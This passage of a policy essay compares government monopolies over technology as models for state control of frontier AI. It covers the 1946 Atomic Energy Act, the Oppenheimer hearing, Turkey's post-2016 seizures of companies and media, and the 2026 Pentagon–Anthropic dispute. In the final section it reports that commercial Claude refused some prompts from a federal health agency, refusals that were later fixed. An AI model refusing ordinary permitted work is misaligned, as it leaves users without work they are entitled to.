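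Anyone who lost property was entitled to just compensation, and the commission set the initial amount. An owner who thought it too low received half of it immediately and could sue for the rest of the property's value. If the commission offered $1 million for a stock of plutonium and a court later valued it at $1.4 million, the owner would get $500,000 at first and another $900,000 after the ruling. Few people lost property, because the government had paid for nearly everything itself during the war.

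Independent researchers could apply for material, and Congress directed the commission to supply enough for "widespread independent research and development activity". No applicant could receive enough to build a weapon. The commission could recall material from anyone who broke its safety rules or used it for a purpose they had not disclosed in their application.

Information needed a different kind of control, because a government can't take physical possession of an idea. Congress created a category, restricted data, for all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. Data left the category only when the commission decided that publication was safe. Quist describes such information as "born classified" because it was secret from the moment somebody produced it, without an official having to classify it. The rule applied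 even to information the government had never owned, so a physicist who worked out part of a bomb design alone, from published papers, was not free to share it.

Before a person could see restricted data, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to investigate their "character, associations, and loyalty". The commission then decided whether giving them access would endanger national security. People claiming compensation for property could have a court value it afresh, but Congress provided no comparable procedure for someone who lost a clearance.

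### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Representative Clare Boothe Luce said that many members disliked the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but feared for national security without them. Congress's main answer was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Each house supplied nine members, no more than five of them from the same party, so the majority party could hold at most ten of the 18 seats. A motion needed a majority of all 18 members, so that party needed an opposition vote if even one of its own members defected.

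The Act required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could summon witnesses, demand documents and hire its own experts. It averaged about 20 staff, according to the Congressional Research Service, when most committees could have only four professionals and six clerks. Every bill on atomic energy went to it. From 1951 the commission also had to submit certain proposals to the committee and wait 30 days, which gave Congress a chance to block them. This requirement first applied to exchanges of restricted data with other countries.

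The committee made little use of these powers before late 1949. It then began pressing a cautious commission to expand its programmes, and some observers credit it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. Later in the 1950s it fought the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, over information that he said was confidential advice to President Eisenhower. Strauss declined another term in 1958. Before confirming his successor, the committee's senators got assurances that the nominee shared their view of how to run the commission.

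A president's allies could not easily shut such a committee out, and its leadership changed with elections. McMahon, a Democrat, lost the chair to a Republican in 1947 and regained it in 1949. This was a strong form of rival oversight, but it had a serious weakness because members of both parties wanted more atomic energy. They defended the commission against critics elsewhere in Congress, and some could no longer tell which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. The limit on party seats did not bring in people who doubted the programme.

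The committee also guarded its information from other legislators. Senator Stuart Symington learned how many atomic weapons the military had only when he joined the Joint Committee in 1971, after 18 years on the Armed Services Committee. By the 1970s critics of nuclear power regarded the committee as a captive of the industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A similar committee today would be weaker in one respect, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not veto executive actions by a simple or concurrent resolution.

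### What secrecy did to research and criticism

Clearances took so long that some soldiers reached the end of their enlistments before the commission approved them, according to the Office of Nuclear and National Security Information. Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb, lost access to American atomic information. Scientists without clearance could study much of nuclear physics but could not see the evidence behind decisions about weapons, which cleared scientists were not allowed to repeat in public.

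The restriction on atomic information outlasted the government's monopoly on reactors. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had compiled from public sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether Congress could make a private citizen's own deductions secret.

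### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a civilian group set up under the 1946 Act to advise the commission on science. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered one anyway in January 1950. Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant with access to secrets.

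In November 1953 William Borden, who had been the Joint Committee's staff director until earlier that year, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Most of Borden's evidence was old, and the commission had known about much of it when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. Eisenhower still ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access while they investigated.

Kenneth Nichols, the commission's general manager, sent Oppenheimer the charges on 23 December 1953, according to the list of documents in Atomic Archive's *The Oppenheimer Affair*. Nearly all concerned Communist friends, relatives and causes, mostly from before and during the war. The last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer could have given up his consultancy, but he contested the charges and replied in March 1954.

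A three-member security board heard the case in private from 12 April to 6 May. The commission had appointed both the board and the lawyer who presented the case against Oppenheimer, and its chairman, Strauss, was an old adversary of his. The proceeding was officially an inquiry, so the rules of a criminal trial did not apply. Before it opened, the board spent a week with the commission's lawyer reading the FBI's file, which Oppenheimer's side could not see. His lead lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance and had to leave the room when secret matters came up. The FBI had also been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and sent Strauss reports on them.

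The commission's lawyer could therefore question Oppenheimer about documents he had not been able to review. In the most damaging exchange, Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 to protect a friend who had mentioned a way of passing information to the Soviets.

Many senior scientists and officials testified for Oppenheimer. The physicist Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, said he would feel safer with public matters in other hands. Groves, who had picked Oppenheimer for Los Alamos, did not think he would knowingly be disloyal, but said he would not clear him now under his reading of the Atomic Energy Act. Under the Act, the commission had to predict whether a person would be a danger, so it could refuse clearance to someone it believed to be loyal.

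The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The board's only scientist dissented. On 12 June, Nichols recommended the same result without relying on that conduct. The commission agreed by 4 to 1 on 29 June, the day before Oppenheimer's contract would have expired. The majority cited his associations and defects of character, two of the three subjects that Congress had told the FBI to investigate. Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the commission, dissented.

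The Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's responsibilities, vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said the process had been flawed and had broken the commission's own regulations.

Open opposition to the government was still possible. Oppenheimer kept his job as head of a research institute in Princeton, scientists protested openly, and the commission published the transcript within weeks, so outsiders could judge the hearing. But Oppenheimer could no longer give informed advice on nuclear weapons, because the government held all the secret evidence and no other employer could give him access to it. Other advisers could see that their advice might later be listed among charges against them. A government that controlled all frontier AI models could exclude a safety researcher in the same way, without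 banning the researcher's opinions.

### How the monopoly loosened

Congress set no end date for the monopoly in 1946, but it wrote that atomic energy legislation would need revision "from time to time". It told the commission to report whenever a civilian use became practical. The commission could license that use only after Congress had had 90 days to consider the report. This process offered a way out of the monopoly, but the commission decided when to start it.

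By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested atomic bombs, so American secrecy protected less than it once had. Eisenhower had proposed international cooperation on peaceful uses in his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, and officials wanted a civilian industry that would help justify what the government had spent. The commission had sent the Joint Committee draft amendments in 1953. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own reactors under licence, though the government still owned the fuel. It also provided for hearings and judicial review of licensing decisions.

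Companies were slow to take up the offer. They worried about reactor accidents, so Congress limited their liability in 1957. A 1964 law made private ownership of fissile material legal again, 18 years after Congress had abolished it, and required companies with power reactors to own their fuel by 1973. The law's supporters wanted nuclear power to run on ordinary commercial terms, without the government buying fuel and leasing it out.

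Commercial interest and foreign competition loosened the atomic monopoly, as a sunset clause might have, but only for some uses. The government opened nuclear power generation to private companies because it had potential customers and the president wanted an industry. Nuclear weapons remained a government monopoly, and restricted data is still a legal category. An AI monopoly might similarly release profitable services to business while denying universities the models that matter most for judging official claims.

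### The monopoly on the five tests

The 1946 Act passes the targeting test because it covered everyone and used a technical criterion to exempt small facilities. The test was easy to pass, since hardly any private owner had a plant to lose and none was a political rival. The Act provided good due process for property but not for people. An owner of plutonium could have a court decide its value, while Oppenheimer faced a board appointed by his accusers and evidence his lawyers could not read.

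The monopoly fails the time-limit test outright. Its oversight was more independent of the president than in any earlier case, but much less independent of the programme. A similar committee overseeing a takeover of AI would need members from both parties and members who thought the project might be a mistake.

Political opposition survived. Republicans won both houses of Congress three months after Truman signed the Act and won the presidency in 1952, and each time they took over the share of control that came with those offices. Academics kept some access, but they needed clearances to work on the most important questions. The Act therefore created a protective monopoly by the definition used here, although it failed one test and had mixed results on two others. The Oppenheimer case shows that such a monopoly can still do real damage to insiders who criticise it.

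### Where the comparison with AI compute fails

Producing enriched uranium takes large plants that use a lot of power, which are as hard to hide as frontier compute. For either, a government could take over facilities above a certain capacity and leave small research facilities alone. Model weights are as easy to copy as restricted data, so a government that seized them would need secrecy rules and clearances as well as guards. If it also wanted to control the methods for training such models, it would struggle, as McMahon did, to separate basic science from dangerous technique. A born-classified rule could then apply to a university researcher who had found a method independently.

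Ownership is the first large difference. In 1946 the government transferred its own factories from the Army to a civilian agency, and few private owners had claims to compensation. Most of today's AI compute belongs to a few private companies, so a government would have to buy or confiscate it. Officials could then reward friendly companies by choosing whom to pay and how much, which the atomic commission had little opportunity to do.

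Fissile material also had few uses in 1946, and newspapers, unions and opposition parties did not need it. Those organisations can use AI to search records, write software or reach voters, and they run it on the same kinds of chips that train frontier models. The commission's power to supply material to researchers and recall it if they misused it was tolerable when it applied to a few hundred laboratories. The same power over general-purpose computing would let an agency supervise much of a country's economic and political life.

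The most important difference is that an AI monopoly could need far fewer people than the atomic monopoly did. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and its successor still depended on physicists, engineers, guards and investigators. Some of them could refuse an order, resign, or tell the Joint Committee what was happening, and the scientists who fought the May-Johnson bill had come from the programme's own laboratories. Advanced AI, unlike a bomb, could do many of these people's jobs, including the work of the analysts who monitor critics and the officials who might object. A committee could then have full legal rights to information but find few people inside the project who knew enough to provide it.

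## Turkey's seizure of companies, media and universities after 2016

Unlike any of the American takeovers, Turkey's fell mainly on the government's political opponents. The authorities began taking over companies critical of the government in 2015 and moved much faster after part of the army attempted a coup on 15 July 2016. Most of the owners had real or alleged links to Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric living in the United States whose followers ran schools, newspapers and businesses in Turkey. Gülen had been an ally of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's prime minister and later its president, but the two fell out. Erdoğan blamed Gülen's followers for corruption investigations that implicated his family and inner circle in December 2013.

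### Trustees before the coup attempt

On 26 October 2015 an Ankara court put trustees in charge of the Koza İpek group. The order covered 22 companies, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. The group's businesses included a gold-mining firm, two daily newspapers and two television channels, and its media were critical of the government. Six days later Turkey held a parliamentary election in which Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party was trying to win back the majority it had lost in June.

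Human Rights Watch (2015) reported that the court said it was acting to prevent crime and protect evidence, and that it linked the group to an alleged coup plot by Gülen's followers. The court did not need a conviction, and according to Amnesty International it based the order on "strong suspicion" that the group was committing crimes.

Police then forced their way into the television channels' building. The trustees cut the broadcasts and removed an editor-in-chief, whom police led out in handcuffs. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) complained that films about camels had replaced the news. The trustees reportedly came from a media group that supported Erdoğan's party (Denti, 2015, *Turkish judiciary seizes major media group*). Koza İpek's newspapers and channels closed for good on 29 February 2016.

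Four days later an Istanbul court appointed trustees to run *Zaman*, a Gülen-linked newspaper that claimed a daily circulation of more than 800,000. The court did not explain its decision, according to *After Zaman seized by govt, is Turkey's independent media set to disappear* (Dundar, 2016). By 6 March *Zaman* was printing pro-government articles. Outlets with no connection to Gülen were also losing their audience. Human Rights Watch (2016) noted that the state-owned satellite company had just dropped two channels. Prosecutors were investigating one for links to Kurdish militants, and the other was close to a far-right party then in opposition.

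These events came before the coup attempt, so it cannot explain them. The stated reasons for the Koza İpek order also don't cover what the trustees did. An official needs control of a company's bank accounts to stop it from financing terrorism, and needs its records to protect evidence, but neither purpose requires choosing what its newspapers print. The government could answer that the order showed foresight, since the court had cited a coup plot nearly nine months before soldiers attempted a coup, but that would not explain why the trustees chose what the newspapers printed. An observer could also compare the stated reason with what officials do if a government took over an AI company to protect its model weights from theft, since guarding the weights would not require officials to decide which newspapers and universities could use the model.

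The government had also begun to change the courts. A law of 1 July 2016 reorganised Turkey's two highest appeal courts and ended the terms of all their members, as described in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *European rights court says Turkey violated 4 judges’ right*. The center is an exile group critical of the government, but many of the figures it publishes are official.

### The coup attempt and the decrees

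The attempted coup killed more than 200 people, according to DW's *Turkey ends emergency rule but eyes terror bill* (2018). The government accused Gülen of organising it, which his movement has always denied. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, concluded that Turkey had faced a "dangerous armed conspiracy" and had good reasons to declare an emergency (Council of Europe, *Turkey had good reasons to declare the state of emergency*, 2016).

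The government said it took the companies because they financed the network behind the coup. Turkish officials also argue that trustees protect a company's assets and its employees' jobs while prosecutors investigate. If a secret network had placed its members in the army and the courts, the government had a strong reason to freeze the network's money and suspend suspected members before any trial.

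Turkey declared a three-month state of emergency on 20 July, and parliament approved it, allowing the government to make law by decree. Its first measures closed 15 universities, 934 schools, 1,125 associations, 104 foundations and 19 labour unions, according to official figures in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey took control of 784 companies over alleged Gülen links*. A decree of 27 July gave the property of closed media outlets to the Treasury without payment.

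By the end of 2025, the total was 151 closed outlets, according to SDIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). They were 34 television stations, 38 radio stations, 6 news agencies and 73 newspapers, magazines and printing houses. The government had reversed another 26 closures. Sales of the closed outlets' property had raised only about 65 million lira, so money was probably not the main reason for closing them.

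The state set up the Savings Deposit Insurance Fund (TMSF in Turkish, SDIF in English) in 1983 to protect bank customers' savings, and the fund later took over failed banks. An ordinary article of the criminal procedure code allowed courts to appoint trustees to run a company during an investigation, as they had already done at Koza İpek. A decree of 1 September 2016 transferred those trustees' powers to TMSF and allowed it to sell or liquidate companies as well as manage them.

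The same decree changed local government. The Council of Europe's congress of local authorities found it incompatible with Turkey's treaty commitments on local self-government, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Venice Commission*.

The government dismissed 129,411 public employees by attaching lists of their names to the decrees, and later reinstated 3,733 by further decrees, according to official figures for 2018 that Dusun Think reported. Those who lost their posts included 4,156 judges and prosecutors. The grounds often included using a particular messaging app, belonging to certain unions or having an account at a bank linked to Gülen, according to Turkish Minute, a news site critical of the government.

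That bank was Bank Asya, which TMSF had taken over in May 2015. From August 2016 to the end of 2025, prosecutors, courts and police asked TMSF for the account details of 834,152 people. The takeover had given the state the bank's customer records, and it used people's dealings with a bank that was legal at the time as evidence against them. An AI company may hold far more revealing records than a bank, because its customers type questions, drafts and plans into its models. A government that seized the company's computers to make them safe could also get those records.

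The purge also reached academics whose dispute with the government had nothing to do with Gülen. In early 2016, more than 2,000 academics had signed a petition urging the government to stop its military operations in the mainly Kurdish south-east. The government later dismissed some of them by emergency decree. Alan describes four of these cases in *Turkey's state of emergency commission dismisses 4 peace academics' applications*.

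### What became of the companies

Official counts of the seized companies vary with the date and the cases included. In July 2026 the finance ministry counted 784 companies placed under trusteeship over alleged links to Gülen, with assets worth 42.3 billion lira at the time of takeover. That would be about $14 billion at the August 2016 exchange rate, but the lira fell over the several years of takeovers, so the true figure is probably lower. In 2019 the head of TMSF gave a higher count of 932 companies, with 57.9 billion lira in assets and more than 44,000 employees, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's state trustee fund nears $20 billion in assets*.

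Many owners got their companies back, which is the best evidence that the system could correct mistakes. By the end of 2025, courts had fully revoked 731 trusteeships, although this total includes cases unrelated to Gülen. But the largest groups did not benefit. Twelve Koza companies went to the Turkey Wealth Fund, a state investment fund that Erdoğan chairs, and the holding company is now called Türk Altın ("Turkish Gold").

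Trustees took control of Boydak Holding, a furniture, cable and energy group, on 18 August 2016, and TMSF took over less than three weeks later, according to Daily Sabah's *Gülen-linked Boydak Holding transferred to Turkey’s regulator body TMSF* (2016). TMSF has been selling the group in pieces. In September 2025 it sold the cable maker to Nakkaş Holding, a Turkish company, for 18.6 billion lira (about $450 million), according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey sells Boydak family’s cable manufacturer seized after 2016 coup attempt*. Mondi, one of the family's furniture brands, is due for auction in February 2027, according to *15 Temmuz sonrası çökülmüştü* (2026) in Samanyolu Haber, a news outlet aligned with Gülen's movement.

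The sales do not by themselves prove favouritism. TMSF usually combines sealed bids with an open auction, and it had cancelled earlier auctions of the cable maker because the offers were too low. Some companies also did well under its management. The clothing group Aydınlı expected its turnover to rise from 1.3 billion lira in 2017 to 2 billion in 2018, according to Daily Sabah (2018), a pro-government newspaper.

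The timing of some sales is harder to defend. In a case described by Turkish Minute, the owners of a profitable company objected that TMSF was selling it before any court had convicted them or issued a final confiscation order. Some had not yet given their defence in court. An owner who is acquitted after such a sale can at best hope for money. Selling or reassigning seized frontier compute would raise the same problem, because a government that had sold a laboratory's chips or given them to a competitor could not easily restore the laboratory, even if a court later ruled in its favour.

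### The commission of inquiry and the European court

In January 2017 the government created the State of Emergency Inquiry Commission to review measures it had taken by decree. The commission could reinstate people, but it began work only in May and made no decisions until December. When Turkey changed to a presidential system, the commission came under the presidency.

The commission closed off a faster route to an outside court before it had decided a single case. Gökhan Köksal, a primary-school teacher dismissed in September 2016, had complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments bind Turkey. In June 2017 the court rejected his complaint because he had not yet tried the commission, Ayasun (2017) reported. Thousands of others in his position now had to apply to the commission first, and those it rejected had to go through the Turkish courts before they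 could take their cases to Strasbourg.

The commission received about 126,300 applications. It accepted 9,600 of the first 98,300 it decided, or about one in ten, according to Bianet's *State of Emergency Commission Rejects 88,700 Applications Since 2017*. The four academics waited about five years for their rejections.

The commission's low acceptance rate could mean that it was unfair or that most of the dismissals were justified. The way Turkish courts handled evidence is a better indication of whether people were treated fairly. A university dismissed one lecturer in August 2016 and told him only that it was acting under a decree, whereas Oppenheimer had at least received written charges and a hearing. The lecturer later learned that his name was on a list of people said to have used ByLock, a messaging app that the authorities associated with Gülen's followers. He asked the judges to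 make the authorities produce the information behind the claim. The judges refused without explanation and upheld his dismissal. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *European rights court rules Turkey violated lecturer’s fair trial rights* reports that the European court found this unfair.

Ten years later, the European Court of Human Rights is still receiving complaints about the dismissals. Its president, Mattias Guyomar, said in September 2026 that about 12,000 had arrived in the previous year, according to Samanyolu Haber's *KHK ihraçları AİHM'nin önünde* (2026). Winning at the court may not bring a remedy in Turkey. Turkish courts had reopened 1,499 terrorism cases over alleged links to Gülen after European rulings, but only 24 had ended in a final acquittal, according to government figures in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in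 post-coup convictions* (2026). The American steel companies, by contrast, recovered their mills because the court that ruled for them could make the government obey.

### An emergency that ended and powers that did not

Turkey's emergency had a formal time limit, unlike Truman's steel order. It lasted three months at a time, and parliament had to approve each extension. But Erdoğan's party and its allies controlled parliament, which extended the emergency seven times. The emergency was still in force when Turkey held a referendum on expanding the president's powers in April 2017 and presidential and parliamentary elections in June 2018.

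The government let the emergency expire in July 2018. One week later parliament passed Law 7145 by 284 votes to 95, according to TRT World's *Turkish parliament ratifies anti-terror law* (2018). The law allowed the authorities to keep dismissing public employees, including judges, for another three years. It also gave governors wider powers to ban gatherings and allowed police to hold certain suspects for up to 12 days without charge. The Turkish Human Rights Association, İHD, called this a permanent state of emergency, partly because the 32 emergency decrees had already made lasting changes to hundreds of articles of ordinary law.

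Law 7145 also extended TMSF's role as trustee for three years. Parliament added three more in 2021, and the mandate expired on 28 July 2024, but TMSF still managed 699 of the companies at the end of that year. An end date gives owners little protection unless the law also specifies who must return the property and when.

In early 2025 parliament revived the mandate for five years and applied it to a wider range of crimes, including money laundering. By the end of 2025 TMSF was trustee of 949 companies with total assets of 880 billion lira, four times as much as a year earlier. Inflation of about 30% explains only a small part of the increase. Most of the new cases had nothing to do with the coup attempt.

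### What an observer could have known in 2016

| Test | Visible by the end of 2016 | Clear only later |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Fails: the authorities had taken over critical media before the coup attempt, and the purge then reached other critics | Courts returned many companies, but not the largest groups |
| Due process | Fails: the government dismissed people by list and took closed outlets' property without payment | The commission rejected most applicants, and some waited about five years |
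| Time limit | Appears to pass: each period of emergency lasted three months | Fails: parliament extended the emergency seven times and then kept many of its powers |
| Rival oversight | Fails: the government had removed thousands of judges, and outside experts could only advise | European rulings came late and often changed little |
| Opposition and academic access | Mostly fails: opposition parties survived, but many critical outlets and 15 universities had closed | TMSF took over more television channels |

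Of the five tests, only the time limit was falsely reassuring. An observer who relied on it in 2016 would have seen a constitutional emergency that parliament had approved and that was due to end in three months. The Venice Commission found that the constitution's rules for declaring an emergency were broadly in line with European standards. The other four tests gave a warning within months, and the targeting test had given one before the coup attempt.

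The evidence is weaker on how much the seizures helped Erdoğan stay in power. Opposition parties kept their seats in parliament and voted against Law 7145, and nobody can say how the 2017 referendum would have gone if *Zaman* had still been in print. But the government had silenced critical newspapers and channels and removed many of the judges who might have restrained it. Both changes made the government harder to remove, so the seizures entrenched it even if every official involved feared another coup.

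The Venice Commission identified a further warning sign in December 2016. The government had dismissed civil servants when it could have suspended them, and had liquidated associations when it could have placed them under temporary control. These temporary measures would have met the immediate danger just as well, and the government could have reversed them for anyone who proved innocent. Observers could see this choice in the decrees before they knew how long the emergency would last or who would buy the companies. The equivalent for AI would be a government that dissolved a laboratory and gave away its chips when it could have guarded the site and paused the dangerous work until a court had heard the case.

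The same system could also be used against other critics. In October 2025, ten years after the Koza İpek takeover, a criminal judge put TMSF in charge of companies linked to TELE1, a television channel critical of the government. By June 2026 TMSF was offering the channel for sale at 28 million lira, according to a parliamentary question from Olgun, an opposition legislator.

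## The Pentagon's action against Anthropic in 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon (the United States Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War) tried to make the AI company Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon, after threatening compulsion, excluded it from military procurement. Nobody seized Anthropic's chips or model weights. (A separate order in June, under export-control law, took two Claude models offline.) Two courts then examined much the same facts and reached opposite results, so an observer needs to know what question a court was deciding before relying on its ruling.

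### Two refused uses and an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military was using Claude.

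In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

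The disagreement became public in January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the two men met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

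### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and Congress had most recently extended it to September 2026. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that whether Hegseth could have used the act against Anthropic depends on what he demanded. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in this analysis he credits the government with several good arguments.

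The act's most familiar power is the priority order, which puts the government's orders ahead of other customers'. If Anthropic had too little computing capacity for all its customers, it would have to serve the Pentagon first, but with the same product everyone else gets. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.

The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Presidents have seldom used the power since, so its limits are largely untested. Read literally, it would cover chips and data centres, so a president could try to use it to ration frontier compute without owning any of it.

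A priority order would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because the Pentagon already had Claude and objected to the terms. The government could argue that Claude without the two bans is the same product, since the weights are the same and only the terms differ. Anthropic could reply that the bans are part of the service and that it sells Claude to no one without them, so the government would be demanding a new product. Federal regulations help Anthropic a little, because by default a firm may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. However, the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

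The government would have a harder time forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer resisted such uses, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has argued that if Congress had meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. The government could answer that the act defines services to include developing critical technology. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question that the Supreme Court has not settled. If a company expresses its values through the way it trains a model, an order to remove the model's limits might compel the company to express values it rejects.

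A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest and go to court immediately, because the act makes refusal a crime. A believable threat can therefore change a company's behaviour before a judge rules. By then, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too, but Anthropic still refused. According to Lawfare, a legal analysis site, the administration had apparently dropped the idea of compulsion by 27 February in favour of a designation and a government-wide ban.

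### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline passed, President Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but he allowed six months for agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during those six months.

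A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Read literally, this ban would have applied to Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing capacity. It could therefore have cut Anthropic off from frontier compute without the government seizing any chips.

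The Pentagon produced the paperwork afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from procurement on security grounds. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of title 10, to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage. The second, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

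Agencies with no military role, including the housing finance regulator, stopped using Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about doing business with it, and the company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

In court, the government defended a much narrower restriction. Its lawyers said that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, and as a general tool for writing software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They conceded that no statute authorised the boycott. But Hegseth had not withdrawn the boycott by late August, and a contractor reading his post in March could not have known that the government's lawyers would abandon it.

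### The government's argument

The government's central argument was that a military cannot depend on a supplier that may restrict its tool during operations. Michael reported that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. A commander under attack can't wait for such a call. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude had also refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

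Michael's memo cited both these events and a technical worry. Nobody can fully inspect how an AI model reaches its outputs, so a hostile supplier might hide unwanted behaviour in a new version, and testers might miss it. The Pentagon therefore has to trust the maker of a model more than it has to trust the maker of a truck. The Pentagon's lawyers added that cancelling Anthropic's own contracts would not have been enough, because Claude could return through a subcontractor.

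Hegseth also appealed to democracy, writing that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. Anyone who worries about unaccountable control of AI should take this argument seriously, even if a company that declines to sell a service for two purposes has much less power than a government that can ban the company.

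The evidence supports the general concern better than the specific accusations. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had asked about, and the company had worked with the health agency to fix the refusals. Anthropic also gave unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. On 17 March Michael declared that the company was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, which the Pentagon tests before installing them. The remaining concern is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a poor reason to forbid an Army supplier from using Claude for unrelated work.

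### Two rulings on much the same facts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It needed two because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Measures under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude |
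| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Control over how a system works, whatever the motive |
| Main evidence | Officials' posts, Michael's memo and emails, Anthropic's account of its technology | Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's stated reasons |
| Deference to the government | Some, but not enough to replace missing evidence | More, because the issue was national security |
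| Speech claim | Anthropic's criticism was a substantial motive | The refusal of contract terms was the cause |
| Due process | The government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to reply | No violation |

Lin suspended all three measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. To prove retaliation, a speaker must show that the Constitution protects the speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

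Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked under the two bans for about two years without recording any supply-chain concern. The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin concluded that officials had sought a deal in private while making an example of the company in public.

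She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, treating Anthropic as essential to national defence, only days before he called it a danger. In April the White House discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. Hegseth's two positions are consistent if the danger lay in the contract terms, because the Pentagon could remove it either by overriding the terms or by replacing the supplier. But the threat does not fit a fear of sabotage, because a company forced to supply its product would have more reason to tamper with it.

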